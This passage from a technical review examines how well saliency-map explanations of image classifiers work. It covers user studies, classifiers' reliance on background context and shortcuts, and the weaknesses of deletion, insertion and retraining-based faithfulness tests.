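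They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal. The team told one group that such signals might be present and told the other group nothing. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, and a method that lists the most influential training pictures. These are the median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely":

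| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject a flawed model. SmoothGrad made them warier, but their median rating only fell from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected a flawed model.

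A separate measurement helps explain the weak effect of SmoothGrad. On dog pictures with a planted tag, its maps for the flawed model had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. Its maps for a sound model on tagged pictures scored 0.73 against the same ideal map. SmoothGrad highlighted the tag almost as much when the model did not rely on it, so even a careful reader could hardly tell the two models apart, despite the seemingly good score for the flawed one.

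*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues for a milder conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes an automatic measure of how well they do so. Such a measure can show that the maps contain signs of the flaw, but it takes an experiment like Adebayo's to find out whether a person would see them.

### Controlling how correct an explanation is

It is hard to isolate the effect of correctness by comparing existing methods, because methods such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad also differ in sharpness, colour and clutter. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by constructing their own explanations. They showed 200 participants jagged curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and similar bumps elsewhere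 did not affect it. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that mattered, but for some groups the team shifted the highlight so that it only partly overlapped that stretch.

Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
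| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that correctness matters to people, and it changes how to read the older results. Colin's team may have found no benefit from higher deletion scores because the scores were poor measures of correctness, or because the methods differed in too many other ways. Baer and colleagues also found signs of a threshold. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and it remains unclear from their test whether 85% is worse than 100%. A gain of a few points on a faithfulness benchmark may therefore not help users.

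Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of the answers right, and many of the rest stayed close to guessing. When asked what the AI used, 23 people across all groups described only the heatmap, for instance saying that the AI focused on the hot areas, and did not mention the curve beneath it.

The experiment cannot show whether heatmaps should be judged by human annotation or by faithfulness to the AI, because the simulated AI always followed the true rule, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task. Baer's team propose varying these two kinds of accuracy separately to test whether people do better with a heatmap of what the AI used or of what it should have used.

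### Misplaced trust and unreadable maps

If the husky classifier came with maps highlighting the animals' faces, an engineer would find them convincing and might approve a classifier that detects snow. A plausible map that is not faithful can mislead people in this way, and it would still score well on measures of satisfaction. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students to rate whether a map gave them enough information and whether, given the map, they trusted the classification. A map of the husky's face could get high ratings on both questions.

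Baer's results show that people's ratings of their own understanding can be a poor measure of their performance. At 55% overlap, participants predicted barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were correct. Ratings correlated with performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people trusted predictions more when an explanation came with them, often without examining the explanation. In Nguyen's experiment, users who saw an explanation for an adversarial dog picture tended to agree with the wrong label more often than users who saw only the confidence score. The HIVE figures are limited evidence of this effect because the study had no comparison group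 without explanations, so it can't show how many of the 67.2% would have believed the wrong predictions anyway.

The effect is not universal. Users of the salient-object detector rejected labels more often than other users, although their maps looked sensible and contained no information about the classifier. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that over-trust could instead come from letting people correct the concepts that a model had recognised in a picture.

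An explanation can also be faithful to the model but useless to people. Colin's team give the example of a complete list of a network's parameters, which would be perfectly faithful. Nguyen's team dropped gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to help anyone. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by showing several kinds of explanation of one model side by side. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding over-trust, but the one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble connecting the explanations. With only three participants, the study can reveal problems with the interface but can't establish that it helps.

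### Why a helpful explanation may still be false

Defenders of faithfulness tests reply that an experiment with people measures too many things at once. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies but did not help with foxes. A different task, group of users or screen can reverse a result. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that users have different questions. Someone may want to know why the classifier labelled an image "sports car", or why it chose that label over another kind of car, and a map suited to one question may mislead someone asking the other.

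*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem. A person and an AI each have evidence on a yes-or-no question, with strengths $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$ that are positive for yes and negative for no. The person answers according to the sign of

$$w_H \ell_H + w_A \ell_A,$$

where the weights reflect how much the person trusts each source. With ideal weighting, the pair is at least as accurate as either alone. But if the two share some of their evidence and the person doesn't allow for that, a *more* capable AI can make the pair less accurate. By the same logic, a team's accuracy could fall after an explanation improves, simply because the person now gives the AI too much weight.

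Results are mixed. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that showing people an AI's prediction tended to improve their decisions, but it found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved them further. In the 2025 study of concept explanations, experts who also had saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% without them, but the sample was too small to rule out chance ($p = 0.09$).

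The stronger part of the reply is that people can succeed with a false explanation. Colin's team give the example of a map that merely encodes the classifier's answer. Anyone who could see it would predict the classifier perfectly and learn nothing about how it works, so they hid the maps during the test. A usefulness test that allows such leaks can give a high score to a map that describes nothing in the model.

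This is a good reason to keep separate tests of faithfulness, but not to give up experiments with people. Cost is a weak reason to skip them, since Colin's team could test a method on one task for about $50 and one Grad-CAM study in HIVE cost $70. The experiments can also guard against false but helpful maps by including a control group whose maps are made without using the model, as Nguyen's and Colin's did. In the husky task, Grad-CAM users far outperformed the group with uninformative maps, so they must have learned something about the classifier. On ImageNet, Nguyen's Grad-CAM users had no such advantage over the control group, and any help they got could have come from any program that finds the object.

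## How much image classifiers rely on context

In their study of object detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues state that localisation scores rely on the assumption that the model uses only the object for its prediction, not the context. If classifiers nearly always worked that way, the objection to the pointing game would matter little, because a correct map would almost always peak on the object.

The pointing game requires only that the model's *strongest* evidence lie on the object, because only the map's peak counts. Scores based on the share of the map's mass on the object require all the evidence to lie there. If a quarter of the model's evidence lies in the context, a perfect map can score no more than 75% on these measures.

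### When context is good evidence

Imagine 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show a car. Roads appear in 80% of the car photographs, which makes 160, and in 20% of the other 800, which also makes 160. Half of the photographs with a road therefore show a car:

$$P(\text{car} \mid \text{road}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.5.$$

The probability that a photograph shows a car rises from 20% to 50% if it shows a road and falls to about 6% if it does not, since only 40 of the 680 photographs without a road show a car. A classifier that did not use roads would therefore discard useful information.

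How much the road matters depends on how clearly the car itself is visible. Roads are four times as common in car photographs as in the others, so a road multiplies the odds of a car by four. The following figures assume that the shape in the picture and the road are independent pieces of evidence:

| What the shape in the picture suggests | Probability of a car from the shape alone | Probability with a road as well |
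|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 50% |
| Blurred shape, 9 times as common in car photographs | 69% | 90% |
| Sharp shape, 1,000 times as common in car photographs | 99.6% | 99.9% |

When a car is clearly visible, the road around it makes almost no difference to an image classifier. The road matters when the car is small, blurred or half hidden. People rely on context in such cases too. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) cites studies in which context helped people recognise objects in low-resolution pictures.

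With the same numbers as in the car and road example, a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph would raise the probability of a horse from 20% to 50%, so using the tag would help a classifier on more photographs from the same collection. In photographs from elsewhere, the tag may be equally common with and without horses. The chance of a horse is then 20% whether or not a photograph is tagged, but before taking the animal into account, the classifier still puts it at 50% with the tag and 6% without. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

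The classifier uses the road and the tag in the same way. They differ in whether the association will hold where people use the classifier, which depends on the world outside the model. The road becomes a shortcut if a car dealer runs the classifier on showroom photographs, and the tag is harmless if the classifier only sorts pictures from the archive it was trained on. Even a perfectly accurate saliency map can therefore show only that a classifier used the road or the tag, not whether it should have. The pointing game doesn't separate good context from shortcuts either, because it counts both as misses.

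### Relevance outside the box

Lapuschkin and colleagues made an early attempt to measure context use in *Analyzing Classifiers*. They computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation for the VOC 2007 test photographs and compared the average relevance of a pixel outside the object's box with that of a pixel inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean relevance per pixel outside the box}}{\text{mean relevance per pixel inside the box}}.$$

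The comparison covered a deep network and a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that summarises local patterns over the whole picture. The Fisher vector model generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear against water and sky. Its ratio was also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which share indoor settings.

The Fisher vector model used little context for cars, bicycles and motorbikes, so the road and the car are a poor example for this dataset. The team thinks the model used little context because all three appear in streets, so seeing a street doesn't help tell them apart. In the calculation above, this is like making roads more common in the photographs without cars, which makes a road weaker evidence for a car.

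Accuracy was a poor guide to what the models used. These are the average precisions, in per cent, for three categories:

| Category | Fisher vector model | Deep network | What the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 | Mostly the water below the boat |
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 | Mostly a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner |
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 | The texture of the wool, and some of the grass |

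The two models recognised horses almost equally well. When the team erased the copyright tag from a photograph, the Fisher vector model's map changed completely, while the deep network's map hardly changed. So when a dataset contains a shortcut, not every model tested on it necessarily uses that shortcut. But the two models differed in training data as well as type. The deep network was trained on ImageNet and a later edition of VOC, and those images may have included fewer tagged horses.

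The team's conclusion that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context is stronger than their evidence supports. The ratio is calculated from saliency maps, so it is only as reliable as those maps. It may also understate the importance of context, because it compares the average relevance outside the box with the average inside it, and the area outside can be much larger. If the box covers 20% of the picture and the ratio is 0.25, half of the total relevance lies outside the box.

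### Removing and replacing the context

Researchers can test how much a classifier relies on context without using saliency maps, by changing the picture and observing how the output changes. Shetty's team did this with COCO, one of the two datasets in the original pointing game. They erased one kind of object at a time from a photograph and used a second network to fill the gap with plausible background. A classifier for "keyboard" should give every version that still contains a keyboard a higher score than the version without one.

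The classifier, built on the VGG-19 network, failed this test in 34% of cases, meaning that erasing some other object lowered the score more than erasing the object itself. In one photograph, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and only 1.99 with the keyboard in place but the monitors erased. The failure rate was 58% for keyboards and 95% for computer mice, even though the classifier's average precision for mice was high, at 0.88. A map that correctly showed what the classifier relied on for "mouse" would therefore often peak on something other than the mouse.

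The 34% figure has errors in both directions. The team erased only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, which leaves out large objects that are easier to recognise. But they counted only other labelled objects as context, so the test misses any reliance on water, sky or grass.

The same team also studied a segmentation model and sorted its dependencies into reasonable and undesirable ones. Erasing a plant changed how the model labelled the pot in 50% of cases, which they consider reasonable because an empty pot looks like a rubbish bin. Erasing cars changed the labelling of roads in 21% of cases and of sidewalks in 22%, which they consider potentially catastrophic for a self-driving car. In real photographs, the model's overlap with the true outline of the road was 0.86 when cars were present and 0.68 when they were not. The pot's label changed more often than the road's or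 the sidewalk's, so the team could not have identified the dangerous dependency from the size of the effect and had to consider how people would use the model.

Training the classifier on edited photographs, with a penalty for failing the test, reduced its dependence on context. The failure rate fell from 34% to 25% overall and from 95% to 36% for mice, while average precision over all categories stayed at 0.60. Two classifiers with the same average precision can therefore differ a great deal in how often a correct map would miss the object.

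Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, replaced whole backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and fish, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, but only 82.3% of the pasted pictures when the new background came from the same group. With backgrounds from a random group, accuracy was 76.3%. Both sets of pictures were pasted, so the 6-percentage-point difference between them is due to the mismatched backgrounds.

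Wrong backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine groups. Xiao's team could not explain why the networks trained on all of ImageNet relied less on backgrounds. Among the networks trained on the nine groups, the more accurate ones tended to do better on backgrounds alone but lose less accuracy when the background was wrong. More accurate networks apparently learn more about both the object and its surroundings.

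In the same work, a network classified about 35% of the photographs correctly in their original form but incorrectly once the object was on a random background. Some of those failures come from the pasting, or from a new background that is typical of the wrong group, so the share of photographs that needed their original background is probably lower. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found a background that made a network answer with the background's group instead of the object's. This figure is a worst case, reached after a search through many backgrounds, so it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

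### Core and spurious features in ImageNet

Averages over nine broad groups can hide large differences between categories. Singla and Feizi (2021) examined 232 ImageNet categories in *Salient ImageNet*. They started from a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because single units in such networks often respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each category, they took the five units that contributed most to its score. They showed crowd workers the photographs that activated each unit most, with heatmaps, and asked whether the highlighted pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They called a feature *core* if it was part of the main object and *spurious* otherwise.

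The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 categories had at least one. For example, they judged fingers to be a spurious feature for "band aid". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 categories and found 630 spurious features among 5,000. These occurred in 357 categories, and in 15 of them all five features were spurious. In the original set, the categories with five spurious features were "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". People usually photograph these things together with a keyboard, a person or a car.

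Counting features doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on them, so Singla and Feizi added mild noise to the highlighted regions and measured the loss of accuracy. A standard ResNet50 was 95.4% accurate on "drake", a male duck. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when the noise was in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it was in core regions, such as the bird's head. A map for "drake" that peaks on the water therefore probably reflects what this network relies on.

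Across all the categories, noise in spurious regions lowered the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise in core regions. Singla and Feizi infer that the networks don't distinguish the two. But they tested each feature on the 65 training photographs in which it was most active, so the spurious regions came from photographs with unusually strong context cues. The result shows that networks can rely on such cues, but probably overstates how much the cues matter in a typical photograph.

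"Spurious" here also means something different from "shortcut". The workers judged whether water is part of a duck, not whether ducks will keep appearing on water. Water is good evidence for someone identifying ducks on a lake, but not for someone identifying them in a market.

### Newer measurements

Networks have improved since these studies, and better ones might rely less on context. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks such as ResNet50; vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them; and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. Most of the models named in the paper are several years old, but they cover a much wider range than those in the earlier studies.

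The team cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and used software to fill in the gaps. The models' accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower when the objects appeared on neutral backgrounds than in the original photographs. Given only the scenery, six representative models still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. The models thus rely mainly on the object, but most would get noticeably fewer images right without the context.

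Bersch's team then varied how well the background fitted the object. They used trained classifiers to rank all the categories by similarity, so that a hen is close to other birds and far from a television, and placed each object on backgrounds from ever more distant categories. Accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points from the best-fitting backgrounds to the worst. CLIP followed the same pattern, so training on text did not remove the dependence on context. Natural scenery mostly interfered with recognition, but in some man-made settings, unrelated objects were easier to recognise than related ones.

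They also looked inside a vision transformer. In some images that it misclassified, many individual patches still indicated the correct object. This is a problem for localisation scores, because a map built from those patches could peak on the object and score a hit even though the object did not determine the answer.

There is less evidence for vision-language models that write free-form answers, and most of it comes from saliency maps. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combined attention weights and gradients into a single map for a whole written answer, and applied the method to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Asked what type of court a photograph showed, the model correctly answered that it was a clay tennis court. Its map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, while people given the same question had concentrated on the player. In another photograph, people followed the body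 of a boat to judge which way the rowers were going, while the map highlighted the oars and the splash.

These examples show that people's attention can be a poor reference for judging whether a map is correct, but they don't show a model relying on context. The question was about the court, so the court's surface is the object and the player is context. A pointing game that used an outline of the court would have counted the map as a hit. Shen also did not erase the surface to check whether the answer depended on it.

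Over many questions, GLIMPSE's maps agreed only weakly with human attention, with a rank correlation of 0.25. But the places where people looked were, on average, at least as important to the model's answers as the places GLIMPSE highlighted, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the model mostly uses other evidence. Shen ran deletion and insertion tests on the human maps as if they were explanations of the model, and they did slightly better than GLIMPSE's. When Shen removed the top 30% of patches, the normalised deletion area was 0.589 for the human maps and 0.617 for GLIMPSE's, where lower is better. An earlier study with a different explanation method and a different model found a correlation with human attention of −0.20, and Shen takes the difference as a sign of how much the result depends on the method.

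### Tumours without the tumour

In medical images, it can be hard to say what counts as legitimate context. One collection of brain MRI scans contains 3,064 slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, showed that a classifier can identify the type with high accuracy even when it gets no information about the tumour itself. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) Wallis and Buvat attribute the classifier's accuracy to the way radiologists chose which slices to include. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one also shows the surrounding anatomy.

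Whether relying on the surrounding anatomy is a shortcut depends on how the classifier is used. If a radiologist will always choose the slice, the anatomy in it indicates the tumour's location, which is a legitimate clue to its type. If a hospital runs the classifier on every slice of a scan, the anatomy no longer provides this clue because nobody has selected the slice, though a saliency map would look the same in both cases.

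The pointing game is unlikely to test maps fairly on this collection. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on it. Both recognised more than 94% of the pituitary tumours, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of those slices. The classifiers may have used the anatomy, or the coarse maps may have missed a small target. Akter's team say their results can't settle which.

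Preparing the images can also introduce cues. According to *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, removing the skull from brain scans before training steers networks towards brain volume. Volume is a well-established sign of Alzheimer's, but here the processing makes it prominent. Such a classifier depends on every later user preparing the scans in the same way.

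Some misleading cues can't be located in the picture. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports on models that predict biomarkers, such as a mutation in the gene BRAF, from images of tumours. The models had learned from features that often occur with the biomarker. Their accuracy was just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction from the tumour's grade alone. It fell substantially within groups of similar patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancer. The misleading evidence may lie inside the tumour, where a map that points to it would get a good localisation score.

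### Where the assumption holds

For photographs of a single large, clear object, the weak assumption behind the pointing game usually holds. Classifiers label most of these pictures correctly from the object alone, but few from the background alone. When a map for such a picture peaks on the background, the map is more likely to be at fault than the classifier, though whole categories, such as "drake", can be exceptions.

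The assumption that a classifier's evidence lies on the object is least safe for small objects that often appear with certain others, such as a mouse beside a keyboard. Context helps a classifier most when the object is small and has other things around it, which is a particular problem for the pointing game's "difficult" subsets. These subsets best separate real methods from a baseline that always points to the centre of the image, but they are also where a map that correctly shows what the classifier used is most likely to miss the object.

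Classifiers rely on context to an intermediate degree for boats, aeroplanes and other things usually seen in one setting, though how much depends on the classifier. The same is true of things that people wear or touch, because an outline of a seat belt, for example, excludes the person and the car seat that usually appear with it. For medical images, a general figure would be of little use, since the cues depend on how each collection was put together.

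The problem is worse for share-of-mass scores, because even models that rely mainly on objects lose accuracy without the background. A correct map of such a model should put some importance outside the object's outline, and a method that doesn't has probably left out part of what the model uses.

Researchers who want to keep using human outlines could erase the object and each of its companions in turn, as Shetty's team did, and keep only the pictures in which erasing the object lowers the score most. A peak outside the outline would then be much stronger evidence of a bad map. This check depends on the quality of the editing, because a classifier may also react to the traces that an erased object leaves behind.

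## Whether perturbation tests measure what the model used

Deletion and insertion tests damage a picture far more than careful editing does. A half-erased photograph is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the classifier's training data, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the picture is damaged, even if the missing pixels held little evidence. Critics of the pointing game prefer these tests, but the tests could share its main fault, which is that the score depends on something other than what the classifier used.

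### Damaged pictures

Petsiuk and colleagues warned about this when they proposed the two tests. If an insertion test pastes pixels onto a plain canvas and the first region to appear is oval, the classifier may confidently label the image "balloon" because of the patch's outline, not because of anything in the photograph. They considered the problem less severe on their blurred canvas, where every method also scored higher.

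The size of the removed pieces matters too. Petsiuk's team built the random masks for RISE from coarse cells because masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack. Removing whole blocks avoids this but assumes that the evidence comes in pieces of about that size. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues removed single pixels in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) to avoid that assumption.

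Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how strange the altered pictures are to the network by comparing its internal response to each one with the closest response to an ordinary picture. About 80% of a method's insertion score accumulated while the picture was still far out of distribution, whereas 80% of its deletion score accumulated while the picture was still fairly normal. Insertion gave similar rankings whichever filling they used, but they attribute this stability to the strange starting picture, which favours any map that quickly makes the picture look normal again.

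They also found that a picture made only of filling is not neutral. For most fillings, the network still confidently named a category.

### How the filling changes the result

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the deletion test on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They removed patches in four ways. Their "black" and "white" fillings were far outside the range of intensities in any test scan. A third filling used the lowest intensity in the scan. The last method, attention masking, blocks a patch inside the transformer's computation, so that nothing has to fill the hole. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

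| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black filling, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. Black patches apparently disturbed the network so much that the choice of patches hardly mattered. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM also swapped ranks, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the swap may be due to chance. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and Poolpol's team don't know whether the ranking would hold for a stronger one.

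Picard's team found larger changes in ranking when they scored more than 15 explanation methods for ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking depended heavily on what they replaced pixels with, such as noise, a constant or a local average.

They then proved that the problem arises even for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$. Adding noise $\xi$ to the pixel changes the output by $w_i \xi$, whatever the pixel's value was. Suppose one pixel has weight 1 and value 10, and another has weight 3 and value 1. Zeroing them changes the output by 10 and 3, so the first pixel matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5, so the second matters more. Picard and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion score when pixels are set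 to zero, while gradient maps and SmoothGrad get it when noise is added.

The two fillings disagree because they test different changes to the pixel. Filling with zeros tests what would happen if the pixel were absent (assuming that zero means absence), and filling with noise tests what would happen if it were slightly different. Strange inputs can't explain the disagreement, because a linear model applies the same rule to every input.

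### Sharp maps, smooth maps and a map without a model

Blurring a saliency map improves one score and worsens the other. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, explain a classifier's answer by searching for a small change to the picture that would alter it. They mark where the change is largest and then blur the map. They tested several amounts of blur on ImageNet:

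| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott's method, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Elliott's method, slight blur | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Elliott's method, strong blur | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Gradient map | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Difference between the photograph and a blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |

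Without blur, their method had the best deletion score of the methods they compared but one of the worst insertion scores. With strong blur, it scored close to RISE on both tests. A team that reports only one of the tests can therefore choose the blur level that favours its method on that test.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, found a similar trade-off between methods. Their method produces sharper maps than RISE. On ResNet50 it did better on deletion (0.105 against 0.114) but worse on insertion (0.481 against 0.554). They suggest that deletion favours maps that pick out the key region sharply, while insertion, which starts from almost nothing, favours maps that also include secondary evidence. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that insertion also favours broad maps for segmentation models,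 so it doesn't rank methods by insertion alone.

The last row of the table is more worrying. Its map only marks where the photograph has fine detail, so anyone can compute it without access to a classifier. Yet it equalled Guided Backpropagation on deletion, beat it on insertion, and beat the gradient map on both. It is a baseline like the dot at the centre of the image in the pointing game. Although perturbation tests do respond to the classifier, a respectable score doesn't prove that the map does.

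### Retraining after removal

*Remove and retrain*, or ROAR, is an attempt to stop the holes from surprising the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed the procedure:

1. Compute a saliency map for every picture in the dataset.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels from each picture.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered pictures. Do this five times to even out chance differences.
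4. Measure the new networks' accuracy. The more it falls, the better the maps identified the important pixels.

Some attribution methods do poorly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP selected the pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

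But ROAR scores a retrained network, not the one that the maps explain. For the invented classifier that relies more on the road than on the car, a correct map ranks the road first, so ROAR removes the road from every picture. The new network then learns to recognise the car itself, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would therefore give the correct map a poor score. The 2018 paper acknowledges that when several features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the *dataset*. In the terms used for suppressor variables, ROAR rewards maps that are true to the data, while deletion and insertion are meant to reward maps that are true to the model.

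Retraining can also introduce a new clue. If a map traces birds closely, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. ROAR also gives a method one score over a whole dataset, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the map of a particular scan is accurate.

Smooth maps have an advantage here as well. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the gap closed when the researchers smoothed their own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented again in 2026) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and its successor, ROAD. A likely reason is that blurry maps cause large blocks of pixels to be removed, and a network can't guess the contents of a block the way it can guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours.

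### Better fillings

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD (*remove and debias*), which fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, rather than retraining the network. With this filling, the ranking of attribution methods was much the same with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Researchers can therefore test the original network, with a fraction of the computation.

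This is an improvement because it removes the objection that ROAR tests a different model. The agreement between the two procedures is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct, because both are biased towards blurry maps.

No filling in Picard's comparison fully managed both to remove the evidence and to keep the picture in distribution for the network. Fillings that removed more evidence pushed the picture further out of distribution, and even software that paints in plausible content didn't solve the problem. The two aims are in tension because the most natural way to fill a hole where a wheel was is to paint another wheel. The team proposed computing, for each network, an image that leaves the features in its second-to-last layer at zero, and taking the filling from that image. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

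Attention masking avoids having to choose what to fill deleted patches with, but it works only for transformers. It also doesn't settle every ranking. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on the full deletion test with attention masking, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead (0.110 against 0.117) over the first 30% of patches.

### Rankings that change from picture to picture

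Tomsett's team borrowed checks from psychology, where researchers ask whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they ask whether it measures the right thing. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used three tests to score four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 pictures. One test removed the highest-ranked pixels first. Another removed the lowest-ranked first, in which case confidence should fall slowly if the attribution map is good. The last changed one pixel at a time and correlated the pixels' importance scores with the resulting changes in confidence.

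When the team replaced the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient times input did best if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP did best if it was random colours. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels first, the order of the methods reversed, with gradient times input last and the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to large plain areas, and painting those areas in the average colour removes little that a classifier can use.

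The team also measured whether each test ranked the methods in the same order on every picture, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every picture, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The tests also agreed poorly with each other. The correlation between the one-pixel test and the test that removed the highest-ranked pixels first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP maps to 0.34 for gradient maps.

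Even with a low alpha, the test can show that one method does better overall with a given filling, because the average scores over 10,000 pictures were precise. But it gives little indication of which method to trust on the next picture. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they present the results as proof that such scores *can* be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Fake-CAM

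Some faithfulness scores are easy to fool. Researchers often multiply the picture by its saliency map, which darkens the parts with low importance, and run the classifier again. Let $p$ be the confidence on the original picture and $o$ the confidence on the darkened one. Three common scores, averaged over many pictures, are:

- **Average drop:** the relative loss of confidence, $\max(0, p - o)/p$. Lower is better.
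- **Average increase:** the share of pictures for which $o > p$. Higher is better.
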